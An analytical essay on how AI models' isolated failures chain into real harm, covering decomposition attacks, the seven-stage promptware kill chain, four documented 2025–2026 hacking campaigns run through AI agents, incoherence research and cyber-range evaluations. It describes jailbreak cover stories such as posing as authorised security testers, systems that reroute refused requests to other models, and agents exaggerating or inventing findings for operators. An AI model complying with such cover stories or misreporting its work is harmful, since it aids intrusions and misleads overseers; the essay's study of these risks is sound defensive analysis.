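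Split attacks usually failed because the agent tried and couldn't do the work. Refusals accounted for the other 2.8 to 32.1 per cent of failures, depending on the agent. The chain formula therefore still applies, but pᵢ now stands for the chance that the agent does a harmless job correctly. To complete 68 per cent of six-step tasks, an agent must get each step right about 94 per cent of the time.

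The 2026 results only partly support Jones and colleagues' prediction that better agents would make these attacks more successful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, smaller models from the same two companies. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and attributed this to overthinking, but they ran the large models only once, and it would be rash to count on overthinking as a safeguard. They also found no consistent relation between the number of pieces and the success rate. Longer chains of independent, equally difficult steps should fail more often, so perhaps the tasks that split into more pieces split into easier ones.

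### A failure that no single answer contains

In a clean decomposition attack, no step is a failure on its own, and the harm appears only when somebody puts the pieces together. The frontier model that wrote a sound program for the 2024 attacker answered correctly, and anyone reviewing the conversation would have approved of it. Jones and colleagues conclude that "even a perfectly aligned frontier model can enable harms" without producing anything malicious.

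One could object that nothing has failed in this case, just as a shop hasn't failed when it sells a ladder to a burglar. I think this is roughly right for the frontier model in the 2024 experiments, which only supplied a useful part.

This argument is less convincing for the 2026 agents. The same agent that refused to falsify an audit record when asked directly would falsify it in six instalments. Its developer presumably wants it not to falsify audit records, even when no sentence mentions falsification. By that standard the outcome is a failure, even though every instalment looks fine. But the agent had no memory of the earlier instalments, so it could not have noticed what they added up to. The agent did well if we assess each answer separately, but the developer's service as a whole, including its accounts and logs, did badly.

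This limits what developers can achieve by training a model on its mistakes. To block the attack one request at a time, the model would have to refuse requests that look just like ordinary office work, which would make it of little use in an office. The alternative is to check requests together over time, which is harder when the attacker spreads them across several accounts or several companies' models.

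### One misled action opens the way to the next

Prompt injections can form another type of chain, in which each action the model is misled into taking changes the situation it faces next. For example, an injected instruction might get an assistant to save a note that misleads it again the following day.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this type as a new form of malware, called promptware. "Kill chain" is a security term for the stages an attack goes through to reach its goal. The paper's kill chain has seven stages, and the right-hand column shows how each applies to the bank.

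| Stage | What happens | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions get into the material the model reads | The assistant opens the forged letter |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its refusals | The assistant makes a change it would normally refuse to make |
| Reconnaissance | The instructions get the model to find out what it can reach | The assistant lists the records and tools available to it |
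| Persistence | The instructions survive in the model's memory or in stored documents | A line from the letter stays in the assistant's notes |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | The line sends the assistant to a web page that the fraudster updates |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or systems | The assistant copies the line into letters that other assistants read |
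| Actions on objective | The model does the harm the attacker wanted | The assistant changes the phone number |

Attackers can skip stages, merge them or run several at once. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), a later analysis of how such attacks are built, also treats the stages as optional and in no fixed order. The fraudster's actual letter used only two of the seven. The assistant changed phone numbers every day, so the fraudster didn't need a jailbreak, and he got what he wanted from a single reading of the letter. However, command and control always requires persistence, because an assistant that hasn't retained the attacker's instructions won't go back to him for more.

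The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, shows how the stages connect. It arrived as an email to an AI email assistant and used a role-playing jailbreak. The email stayed in the assistant's database, where later searches could retrieve it. The assistant then leaked data and copied the instructions into the emails it sent, which other people's assistants read in turn. When each stage depends on the previous one like this, pᵢ has to be the chance that a step works given that the earlier steps have worked. That can be far higher than the chance that the step works without them. For example, an email from a colleague's own account, in the colleague's style, is more likely to fool its reader than one from a stranger.

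Some stages also change the other numbers in the formula. Persistence gives the attacker more attempts without more work, because the saved instructions reach the model repeatedly. Lateral movement gives him more targets. Command and control makes it much easier for him to recover from setbacks, because he can change his instructions.

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, many of them demonstrations by security researchers. None went through more than five stages. Those with four or more made up none of the three cases from 2023, seven of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. Brodt and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks are getting more elaborate. That is plausible, but the sample consists of prominent cases, and researchers have an incentive to outdo earlier demonstrations. The stages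 are also counted loosely, since a malicious email that merely sits in an inbox until the assistant retrieves it counts as persistence.

In the same data, the models did little of the planning. The paper's table marks reconnaissance, the stage at which a model might work out the next steps for itself, in only one of the 36 cases. In many attacks, whoever wrote the attack had fixed the steps in advance for a particular application. Only two cases had command and control through prompts, so in most of the others the attacker could not redirect the model once the attack was under way without first using it to install ordinary malware.

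Because most stages are optional, blocking one doesn't necessarily stop an attack. If the bank wiped its assistant's memory every night, it would delete any instructions saved there, but the assistant would still change the phone number the first time it read the fraudster's letter.

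## What documented campaigns show, 2025 to 2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, investigators described four campaigns in which attackers used AI agents to break into computer systems. These attackers ran the agents themselves, unlike the fraudster, who exploited the bank's assistant. They still had to get the models to do things a developer would want them to refuse, and in three of the four campaigns they told much the same lie, that the work was a legitimate security test. The campaigns differ more in how much planning the attackers left to the agents.

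### An espionage campaign with human approvals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

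The group had built a framework around Claude Code, mostly from publicly available security tools. An operator entered a target, and the framework gave many copies of Claude small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. The framework tracked what had succeeded, moved the attack from one phase to the next and adapted later requests to earlier results.

Human operators made the larger decisions, choosing the targets and approving the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final selection of data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a system, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours working through a database, and the operator spent five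 to twenty minutes. On these figures, the human contributed roughly 1 to 14 per cent of the working time.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second. No person types that fast, so this is good evidence that nobody directed each action by hand. The percentage is less certain, because it depends on how one weighs a ten-minute decision against a four-hour scan. Anthropic also puts the humans' share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", but this appears to count only tactical work. It leaves out choosing the targets and building the framework, which are a large part of planning a campaign.

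The safeguards failed at the start. The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. They also split the work into tasks that each looked harmless on their own, as in a decomposition attack. Anthropic's descriptions of this are hard to reconcile. It says that Claude carried out the tasks without access to the wider malicious context, but also that Claude kept track of operations over several days and documented the whole attack. A copy of Claude that checked one password may well have lacked the context. The copies that documented the whole intrusion had plenty of it, so the false story about security testing must have been the main reason they complied. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

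Some of Claude's errors hindered the attackers. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Pelrine built his game around the one error he wanted KataGo to make, but GTG-1002 also got errors it didn't want.

Outsiders have not been able to check much of this account. The Express Tribune reported that several analysts had criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other security firms look for the same activity in their own data. Without them, Anthropic is the only source for the attribution to China and the 80 to 90 per cent figure. The newspaper also cited experts who saw the campaign as human planning combined with automated execution, rather than the work of a fully autonomous attacker.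 Anthropic's description of the approval points supports their view. The company could observe only the group's use of Claude. It believes that the group later handed its access to other teams, but it doesn't describe their work.

### A beginner with a stolen agent

The second case has much better evidence about what the human did, because the attacker left his conversations with AI agents on a server he had broken into and was using to attack others. The server's owner downloaded his working directory before cleaning the machine and passed it to the research group OALABS. The group's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, draws on more than 1,000 sessions, including his prompts, the tools the agents used and the reasoning the models wrote out. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

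The attacker mainly used Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, and to a lesser extent Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. His copy of Claude was stolen from a software developer who used it to design websites. Somebody compromised the developer's server in early February 2026 and copied the whole installation two weeks later. The attacker had other stolen copies in his archive, which Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) takes as a sign that he routinely hijacked other people's agents.

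His prompts were often as vague as "recon this", meaning that Claude should find out what it could about a system. According to HEAL Security's *Hackers Using Claude and OpenAI’s Codex for Exploitation, and Data Exfiltration Activities*, he supplied addresses and domains, and once, when telling the agent to attack three targets, wrote "I authorize all commands, don't prompt me". Claude found exposed services, looked up known weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed its access and copied the data. It then wrote a report on each victim, estimating what the data might be worth, and ranked the companies in a file called "Goldmine".

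All this took very little persuasion. The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, a simulated attack that an organisation commissions to test its own defences. In over 1,000 sessions, Claude raised nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker usually responded by rewording the request in milder terms. The count probably understates how often the models refused, since HEAL Security says that Codex tended to refuse direct hacking tasks more than Claude did, yet only one violation was recorded for Codex. Even so, the false story appears to have worked nearly every time he used it.

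Most of the violations came up when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a genuine tester has little reason to know. He eventually got a list of options anyway, including extortion and selling the data. OALABS also ran into several policy violations when it used Claude to build a tool for analysing the logs. Its researchers doubt that even people can reliably tell a commissioned attack from a criminal one by looking at the work.

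This attacker needed the agent to make the same error repeatedly, and between errors the agent worked competently on the task he had set. This is close to the variant of the bank story in which a single jailbreak gets the assistant to adopt the theft as its own task. The steps were also correlated, because a cover story that gets a model to scan a network will often get it to break into the network too.

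The attacker was not an expert. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and the investigators found it. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that he seemed to lack. But the logs contain no evidence that he made any money. He took an encrypted wallet from a system holding close to 70 bitcoins and had Claude design a way to guess the password using fourteen hacked machines at once, but there is no sign that this succeeded. He may have sold the data somewhere the logs didn't cover, or he may have had no plan for making money and the agents didn't supply one.

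### A campaign prepared for refusals

CyberCartel, the group behind the third campaign, has attacked Latin American businesses since at least 2012. On 21 October 2026, the security start-up Straiker published a report on the group's new methods. Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026) reports more than 400 targets, including banks and payment companies, and mentions signs of a link to Mexico.

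The group had previously worked by hand and with fixed scripts. According to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*, it now combined several models in one system built on PentAGI, a publicly available framework for automated security testing. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS News's *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, xAI's Grok collected information about targets on the web, four agents based on Claude models looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model ran the whole operation as "commander".

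CyberCartel described its requests as academic work, authorised tests or internal audits, and the models often complied. When Claude refused a request, the group's system automatically passed it to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Kimi also refused, the system ran attack code that the group had written in advance.

CyberCartel had in effect built the replacement test into its software, so a refusal at any one step didn't end the campaign. Refusals still have some value. The group had its prepared code before it had agents, and Straiker says the agents made its attacks dramatically faster and more efficient. If every model had refused every request, CyberCartel would presumably have been back to its old methods and pace. It is unclear how often the models refused and how well the prepared code worked when they did.

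The extent of the damage is also unclear. Straiker's main evidence is a copy of a database from the group's systems, which it found on 24 September. The database held 4,493 records, including 2,911 email addresses and 903 account numbers, along with passwords, access keys and more than 200 security flaws in the targets' systems. The news site The Information confirmed seeing records of sensitive data stolen from one institution. But Straiker named no banks and did not say how many institutions the group had breached or how much money it had taken.

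Some of the coverage went further than the evidence. Tom's Hardware claimed in the headline of *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* that the group stole passwords and details from over 400 institutions. Business Today points out that 400 is the number of organisations targeted, and that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. Anthropic revoked the credential the group had used, which supports the claim that the group used Claude but doesn't show what the attacks achieved. A start-up that sells security also has some interest in a frightening story, and its chief executive used the occasion to say that companies were not ready.

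### "Go on"

On 8 November 2026, the security researchers Malbear Labs published an account of an attack they call Operation Snowball. While searching the internet for exposed directories, they had found one that an attacker had left unprotected. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it contained more than 70 session transcripts and reports by the attacker's agent on its own progress. For over two weeks, the agent had been attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations whose systems the provider hosted.

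Some of the operator's messages, translated from Chinese, were as short as "Go on" and "Stop". In others, the operator chose the range of addresses to attack, declared three internal machines off limits and asked about weaknesses the agent had listed. According to Malbear, the operator handed the break-in over to an AI and checked its progress now and then.

The agent broke into the provider's network on its own and moved from there to further systems. When security software blocked one of its attempts, it changed its approach without instruction, and when the software blocked one of its tools, it wrote a substitute. This is the clearest evidence among the four campaigns of a model recovering from setbacks.

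The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model. The operator gave it a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts. There is no record of the same requests without the prompt, so it is unclear how many the model would otherwise have refused.

A message like "Go on" suggests that the agent had stopped. If so, the campaign might fail the removal test fairly soon, because the agent would sit idle until somebody replied. But at those moments the operator would have been contributing hardly any of the plan, only permission for the agent to continue with its own, and a few lines of code could have sent the same message every hour.

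The agent reported reaching customers' billing records and a database that Malbear described as holding millions of patient records. It isn't known whether Malbear checked this with the victims, whether the data ever left their systems, or whether the attack got into all 13 organisations. The agent's reports are weak evidence, because Claude often exaggerated its successes to GTG-1002. Malbear thinks the operator was probably of Chinese origin but does not link the operator to a state.

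### Planted text and the victim's own agent

An attacker can also plant text that misleads the victim's agent, as the fraudster did with his letter. The compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, in February 2026 may be a real example. Somebody published an altered version of Cline that quietly installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of developers who updated. It was available for about eight hours on 17 February. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), a log from a forensic investigation that used an AI agent, records that an attacker had obtained the credentials for publishing Cline's software, and rates the actual harm as minimal because the added program was harmless. The investigation did not establish whether that attacker or a third party had published the altered version.

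No one has confirmed that planted text misled an agent into exposing those credentials. If it did not, the case is an ordinary credential theft from a company that makes an AI product. Researchers' demonstrations, such as the Morris II worm, are firmer evidence that planted text can carry an attack through several steps, though they had no real victims.

### Who did the planning

The table assigns the five planning jobs in the four campaigns. "Framework" means ordinary software that the attackers set up around the models.

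| Planning job | GTG-1002 | The 14 companies | Latin American banks | Operation Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Human | Human, though Claude suggested ways to profit | Human | Human |
| Dividing the goal into steps | Model and framework | Model | Model and framework | Model |
| Ordering the steps | Model and framework, with human approval of each escalation | Mostly model | Mostly model, with Claude as "commander" | Model |
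| Recovering from setbacks | Framework adapted to results; human part unclear | Human reworded blocked requests; otherwise unclear | Framework switched models, then used prepared code | Model |
| Judging success | Human, checking the model's claims | Model confirmed access and wrote reports; human read them | Unclear | Model reported; human reviewed |

Several of these entries are judgements from incomplete accounts, and the ones for the Latin American banks are the least certain. The framework entries need particular care, because people may have planned the steps that a framework carries out automatically. After Claude refused a request, CyberCartel's system automatically sent it to Kimi, following a rule that someone in the group had written in anticipation of a refusal. Crediting "the AI" with everything that happens automatically would count this human planning as the model's and overstate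 the model's share.

The evidence is strongest for the first row. In all four cases, a human chose whom to attack, and the agent did not start the campaign. The model's part grows quickly in the later rows. None of the four is the pure case, in which a human does all five jobs. GTG-1002 comes closest, because its framework gave Claude many separate tasks and its operators kept the important decisions, but even there Claude worked out for itself how to explore a network.

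### Has the human's share shrunk?

The table, read from left to right, suggests that it has. In September 2025, a professional team approved every escalation, whereas a year later an operator checked in occasionally and typed "Go on".

Some evidence beyond the four cases supports this. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that GTG-1002's operating model has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that frameworks such as PentAGI now give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling. CyberCartel built on PentAGI. In October 2026, the security firm NorForge described Cairn, a system that takes a target and an objective and coordinates agents that try to break in. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels with likely links to malicious activity.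 The targets included websites of the farm equipment maker Deere, which said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information.

Other cases don't fit the trend well. In August 2025, before GTG-1002 came to light, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Warns of ‘Sophisticated’ Cybercrime Via Claude LLM* describes how Claude decided which data to take, set the ransom amounts and wrote the ransom notes. So a model was already making some strategic decisions at the beginning of the period, in an operation where Anthropic later said humans were "very much in the loop".

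Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose DeepSeek agent searched for targets and started attacks by itself. The impact Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work. Counting autonomous actions would have made the agent look like the main participant, even though the attacker may have carried out most of the successful actions.

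Hard numbers are scarce, but some come from a series of breaches at nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, which the research firm Gambit Security attributed to a single hacker. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican Records*, the hacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which produced 5,317 commands in 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt. Claude Code ran around 75 per cent of the remote commands. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80 to 90 per cent Anthropic estimated for the earlier espionage campaign, because the two percentages measure different things, and neither measures planning. The prompt count doesn't measure planning either, since a prompt could be a page of detailed instructions or two words of encouragement.

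The change from the first column to the last can't be read only as a change over time, because the operators differed as well as the dates. A state espionage group has good reasons to approve each escalation, since a clumsy intrusion can expose an operation that took months to prepare. A beginner who steals other people's agents may not care, or may not know what to look for. If GTG-1002 ran its campaign again today, it might keep all its approval points, however capable the agents had become.

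The kind of work the human contributes may also have changed. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Orchestration means setting up agents, giving them the right tasks and combining their results, which is itself planning. On this view, the best attackers have handed over the technical work but kept much of the planning. The beginner in the 14-company case handed over most of the technical work and most of the planning, and there is no evidence that he profited.

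The human share of the hands-on work was already small in September 2025, so it could not shrink much further. Since then, at least one operator has relied on a model for more than two weeks to do nearly all the work of dividing the operation into steps, ordering them and recovering from failures. A handful of cases can't show whether many others do the same.

### How these cases came to light

Investigators mostly learned about these campaigns because the attackers were careless. One attacker kept his logs on someone else's server, and another left a directory open to anyone. NorForge worked from control panels that their users had exposed to the internet. Cisco Talos collects prompt logs that attackers leave on machines, and writes in *Keep going bro, you've got this* that "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts".

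Careless attackers may well delegate more to models than careful ones do, in which case the published cases exaggerate how much planning attackers in general leave to models. But a careful group that ran an open model on its own hardware could delegate everything without appearing in any of these studies, since Anthropic sees only the use of its own models.

Delegation also creates evidence, because an agent that does the planning writes much of it down. GTG-1002's copies of Claude documented every phase without being asked each time. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions and then breaks into a company by hand leaves much less evidence of what the model contributed. Security firms and journalists are also less likely to publish such a case, since criminals have been breaking into companies by hand for decades.

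## Whether isolated failures can add up to a catastrophe

The attackers in these campaigns stole data and passwords. That is a long way from a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills thousands of people or leaves a country without electricity for weeks. Some people doubt that isolated failures could ever lead that far. Their argument runs as follows:

- A catastrophe takes many steps, all directed at one end.
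- A model's failures on adversarial inputs are not directed at anything.
- So these failures don't cause catastrophes.

One participant made a version of this point in the discussion under *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. They wrote that an adversarial example makes an AI's output wrong, but not "wrong in an optimized way", and that this usually makes it harmless.

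The same participant allowed an exception. A language model learns to imitate goal-directed characters because its training text is full of them, and a strange input might make it imitate one at the wrong moment. In the post's extreme example, somebody types an odd prompt years after a model's release, and the model continues it as a superintelligence bent on making paperclips would. The sceptic's argument therefore covers only errors that end with the wrong output, not a bank assistant that adopts the theft as its task after a single jailbreak.

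In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith points out that image classifiers can be reliable enough for real use even though they make mistakes on adversarial examples that wouldn't fool a person. He thinks the same might hold for AIs with strange, inhuman motivations, as long as they behave safely on the dangerous inputs they actually meet. But if anyone can send a model inputs, those will include whatever attackers have found.

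Without an attacker, the sceptic's argument is strong. Suppose a catastrophe required five particular failures in a row, and each happened by accident once in a billion requests. The chance that five given requests produced all five failures would be one in 10⁴⁵, which is too small to worry about.

### Bias and variance in a model's errors

Whether failures are undirected is partly an empirical matter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no goal at all. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

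Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers then defined incoherence as variance's share of the error:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no common direction. In the invented example below, four assistants each read the amount on the same £100 electricity bill four times.

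| Assistant | Answers (£) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110, 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 90, 110, 90, 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 104 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| D | 100, 100, 100, 140 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 75% |

A and B have the same total error. A customer could correct A's by subtracting £10, but nobody could correct B's that way.

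Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in summer 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers per question. When they asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about disconnection, it gave a different response nearly every time.

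The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone could produce this pattern, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

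The effect of model size, by contrast, depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

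Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They still worry about badly chosen goals that developers train into a model by mistake, and think such goals deserve relatively more attention.

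### What a high share of variance leaves open

Critics on LessWrong objected that incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. In the table, C and D are equally incoherent, but D's error is a hundred times larger. D also has the same bias as A, whose incoherence is zero. One critic imagined a model with a tiny bias and a variance that was larger but still very small. Nearly all of its error would be variance, yet it could be extremely capable, so the critic saw no reason to be reassured by its incoherence.

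A member of the research team replied that such a model would still be better to have. If it pursued an unintended goal, it would be less likely to pursue the same one in every copy and over a long period. The team wanted to know what the remaining failures look like, however rare they become. Another member conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post.

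The reply is reasonable, but the measure still doesn't work as a test for aims. Another objection from the same discussion is that a model can make a consistent error because it lacks an ability. KataGo misjudged rings in game after game, which would count as a large bias, even though its aim was to win. Conversely, varied behaviour can serve a goal, as when a good player of rock, paper, scissors chooses moves at random because that is the best way to win. A hidden aim could also escape measurement if the model behaved well during the tests. The researchers also say that their method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer.

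A more important limit for the sceptic's argument is that nobody in these experiments was trying to make the models fail. The answers varied because of random sampling and, for the multiple-choice questions, because the researchers changed the worked examples given with each question. The results therefore somewhat support the claim that failures in ordinary use are undirected, but they provide little evidence about failures that somebody has searched for.

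An attacker can use either type of error. He can build his plan around a trick that always works, and he can repeat one that works only sometimes. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. An attacker who keeps his successes and retries the rest provides that correction, so he gets consistent results even though the model's behavior varies.

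### Direction from outside the model

A series of model failures can be directed at a catastrophe even if no single failure is, just as a bricklayer can build a wall from bricks that have no tendency to form one. The sceptic therefore can't rule out a directed series by showing that each failure is undirected. A catastrophe may well need direction, but a human attacker can supply it instead of the model.

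To repair the argument, the sceptic would have to add that nobody else directs the failures. That is a claim about the people who use the model, so measuring the model's own errors cannot establish it. It is already false for smaller harms, which attackers have caused in real campaigns by directing a model's failures.

The attacker also makes the accidental rate of failure much less important. Another participant in the forum discussion argued that an AI will occasionally hit an adversarial input if such inputs turn up once in a billion, and never will if they turn up once in 10⁵⁰⁰. This is right for inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker is limited by how hard such inputs are to find. Random draws don't measure that, as the experiment in *Adversarial Spheres* illustrated.

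So the argument fails as it stands, but the sceptic has better reasons to doubt that attackers would succeed in causing a catastrophe.

### The limits of a human planner

A human attacker's plan is limited by the attacker's own abilities. A superhuman planner could think of routes that no human would consider and coordinate thousands of actions. Scenarios in which an AI takes over the world usually depend on such abilities, which a human doesn't gain from a collection of jailbreaks. One person would also probably lose track of a plan that needed ten thousand failures, each with its own specially written input.

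This reply does reduce the maximum harm, but not obviously to below the level of a catastrophe. People planned world wars and genocides long before AI models existed, but they had states and armies to carry out the plans, which a small group of attackers doesn't have. If such a group has a workable plan but lacks expertise and labour, a model that it can trick into supplying them would help it more than a better planner would.

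How much human planning limits an attack therefore depends on what was holding the attackers back. Planning may well be the obstacle to taking over the world, but a group that wants to attack a water company could easily be held back because none of its members know how the pumps work.

### What the model adds

The attacker might also have managed without the model. If the replacement test shows this for the most dangerous harms, the model's failures matter little, even though an attacker directs them. In biology, researchers have run an experiment that comes fairly close to testing this.

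For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and gave the other 77 access to both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Neither group received protocols or any laboratory training beyond safety.

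The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Participants could therefore get at least some of the help that an attacker would normally need a jailbreak to get. The trial thus gives an idea of what novices gain once an important safeguard has failed.

People with access to models gained little from it. Four of them (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) of those with only the internet. These numbers are too small for the difference to be meaningful.

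Some results suggest that models helped participants make partial progress. In one of the core tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded in that task about six days earlier. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher success rate in 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they pooled the tasks and estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included no effect and a slight disadvantage.

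The models' errors in the chat logs may partly explain why they didn't help more. They gave usable instructions for growing cells, but frequently got genetic sequences and materials wrong when the task required specific ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence for the sceptic's view of novices using mid-2025 models, because a randomised comparison in a real laboratory is more informative than quiz results. But only nine people finished the core tasks, and the data are compatible with models having more than doubled the chance of finishing or cut it by three quarters. Much stronger models have come out since. The researchers also chose the goal and divided the work into tasks, so the trial couldn't show whether models help novices to plan.

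Even a modest gain can matter if many groups try. Suppose a hundred groups attempt an attack, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5 per cent. If access to a model multiplies each group's chance by 1.4, that figure rises to about 13 per cent. How alarming this is depends mostly on how likely the attack was to begin with and how many people it would kill, and the trial measured neither.

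### Harms that need only a few good answers

The novices got stuck at many different points, so a single good answer would not have let most of them finish. An experienced team that already had the laboratory, materials and training might need only one, because it could be stuck on a single problem.

A catastrophe takes many steps directed at one end, but the team carries out nearly all of them itself and needs the model to fail only at the step it couldn't manage. If one answer is decisive, a sceptic might fairly say that the model has leaked a secret, much as a careless expert or a badly chosen library book might, rather than that its failures have added up, but the harm is no smaller.

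In such a case, one isolated failure can help the attacker more than a hundred answers would help a novice, and it is harder to detect among ordinary requests. We can't estimate how common such cases are from the biology trial, because it excluded the kind of people who would need only one answer. The chain formula should likewise count only the steps the attacker can't do himself, so a plan with fifty steps may require fewer than fifty failures from the model.

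### When the planner is an AI

The limits of human planning matter less if the attacker can leave the planning to another AI. The Go adversary, whose attack Pelrine copied, is a small example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how many steps in a row an AI can plan and carry out by itself when attacking computer networks.

Its best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network in which the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), this takes 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and working out how unfamiliar software functions. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight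 Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. The earlier results in the table come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Earlier results | By May 2026 |
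|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10, with a newer version |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 |

If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, an agent that completed six attempts in ten would have to get through each step, including retries, about 98 per cent of the time. No model had completed Cooling Tower, another simulated attack, before the newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts.

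These networks were easy targets because they had no active defenders, the agent started with access to the network, and the designers had planted the weaknesses that made the attack possible. A model could therefore succeed by finding a route the designers had created, which takes less planning than searching for one that might not exist.

AISI's newer test, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates a company that does sensitive research. The agent is given only its objective, which is to gain administrative control of the research systems. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the numbers as 12 out of 12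 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost one further run to an unrelated technical fault.

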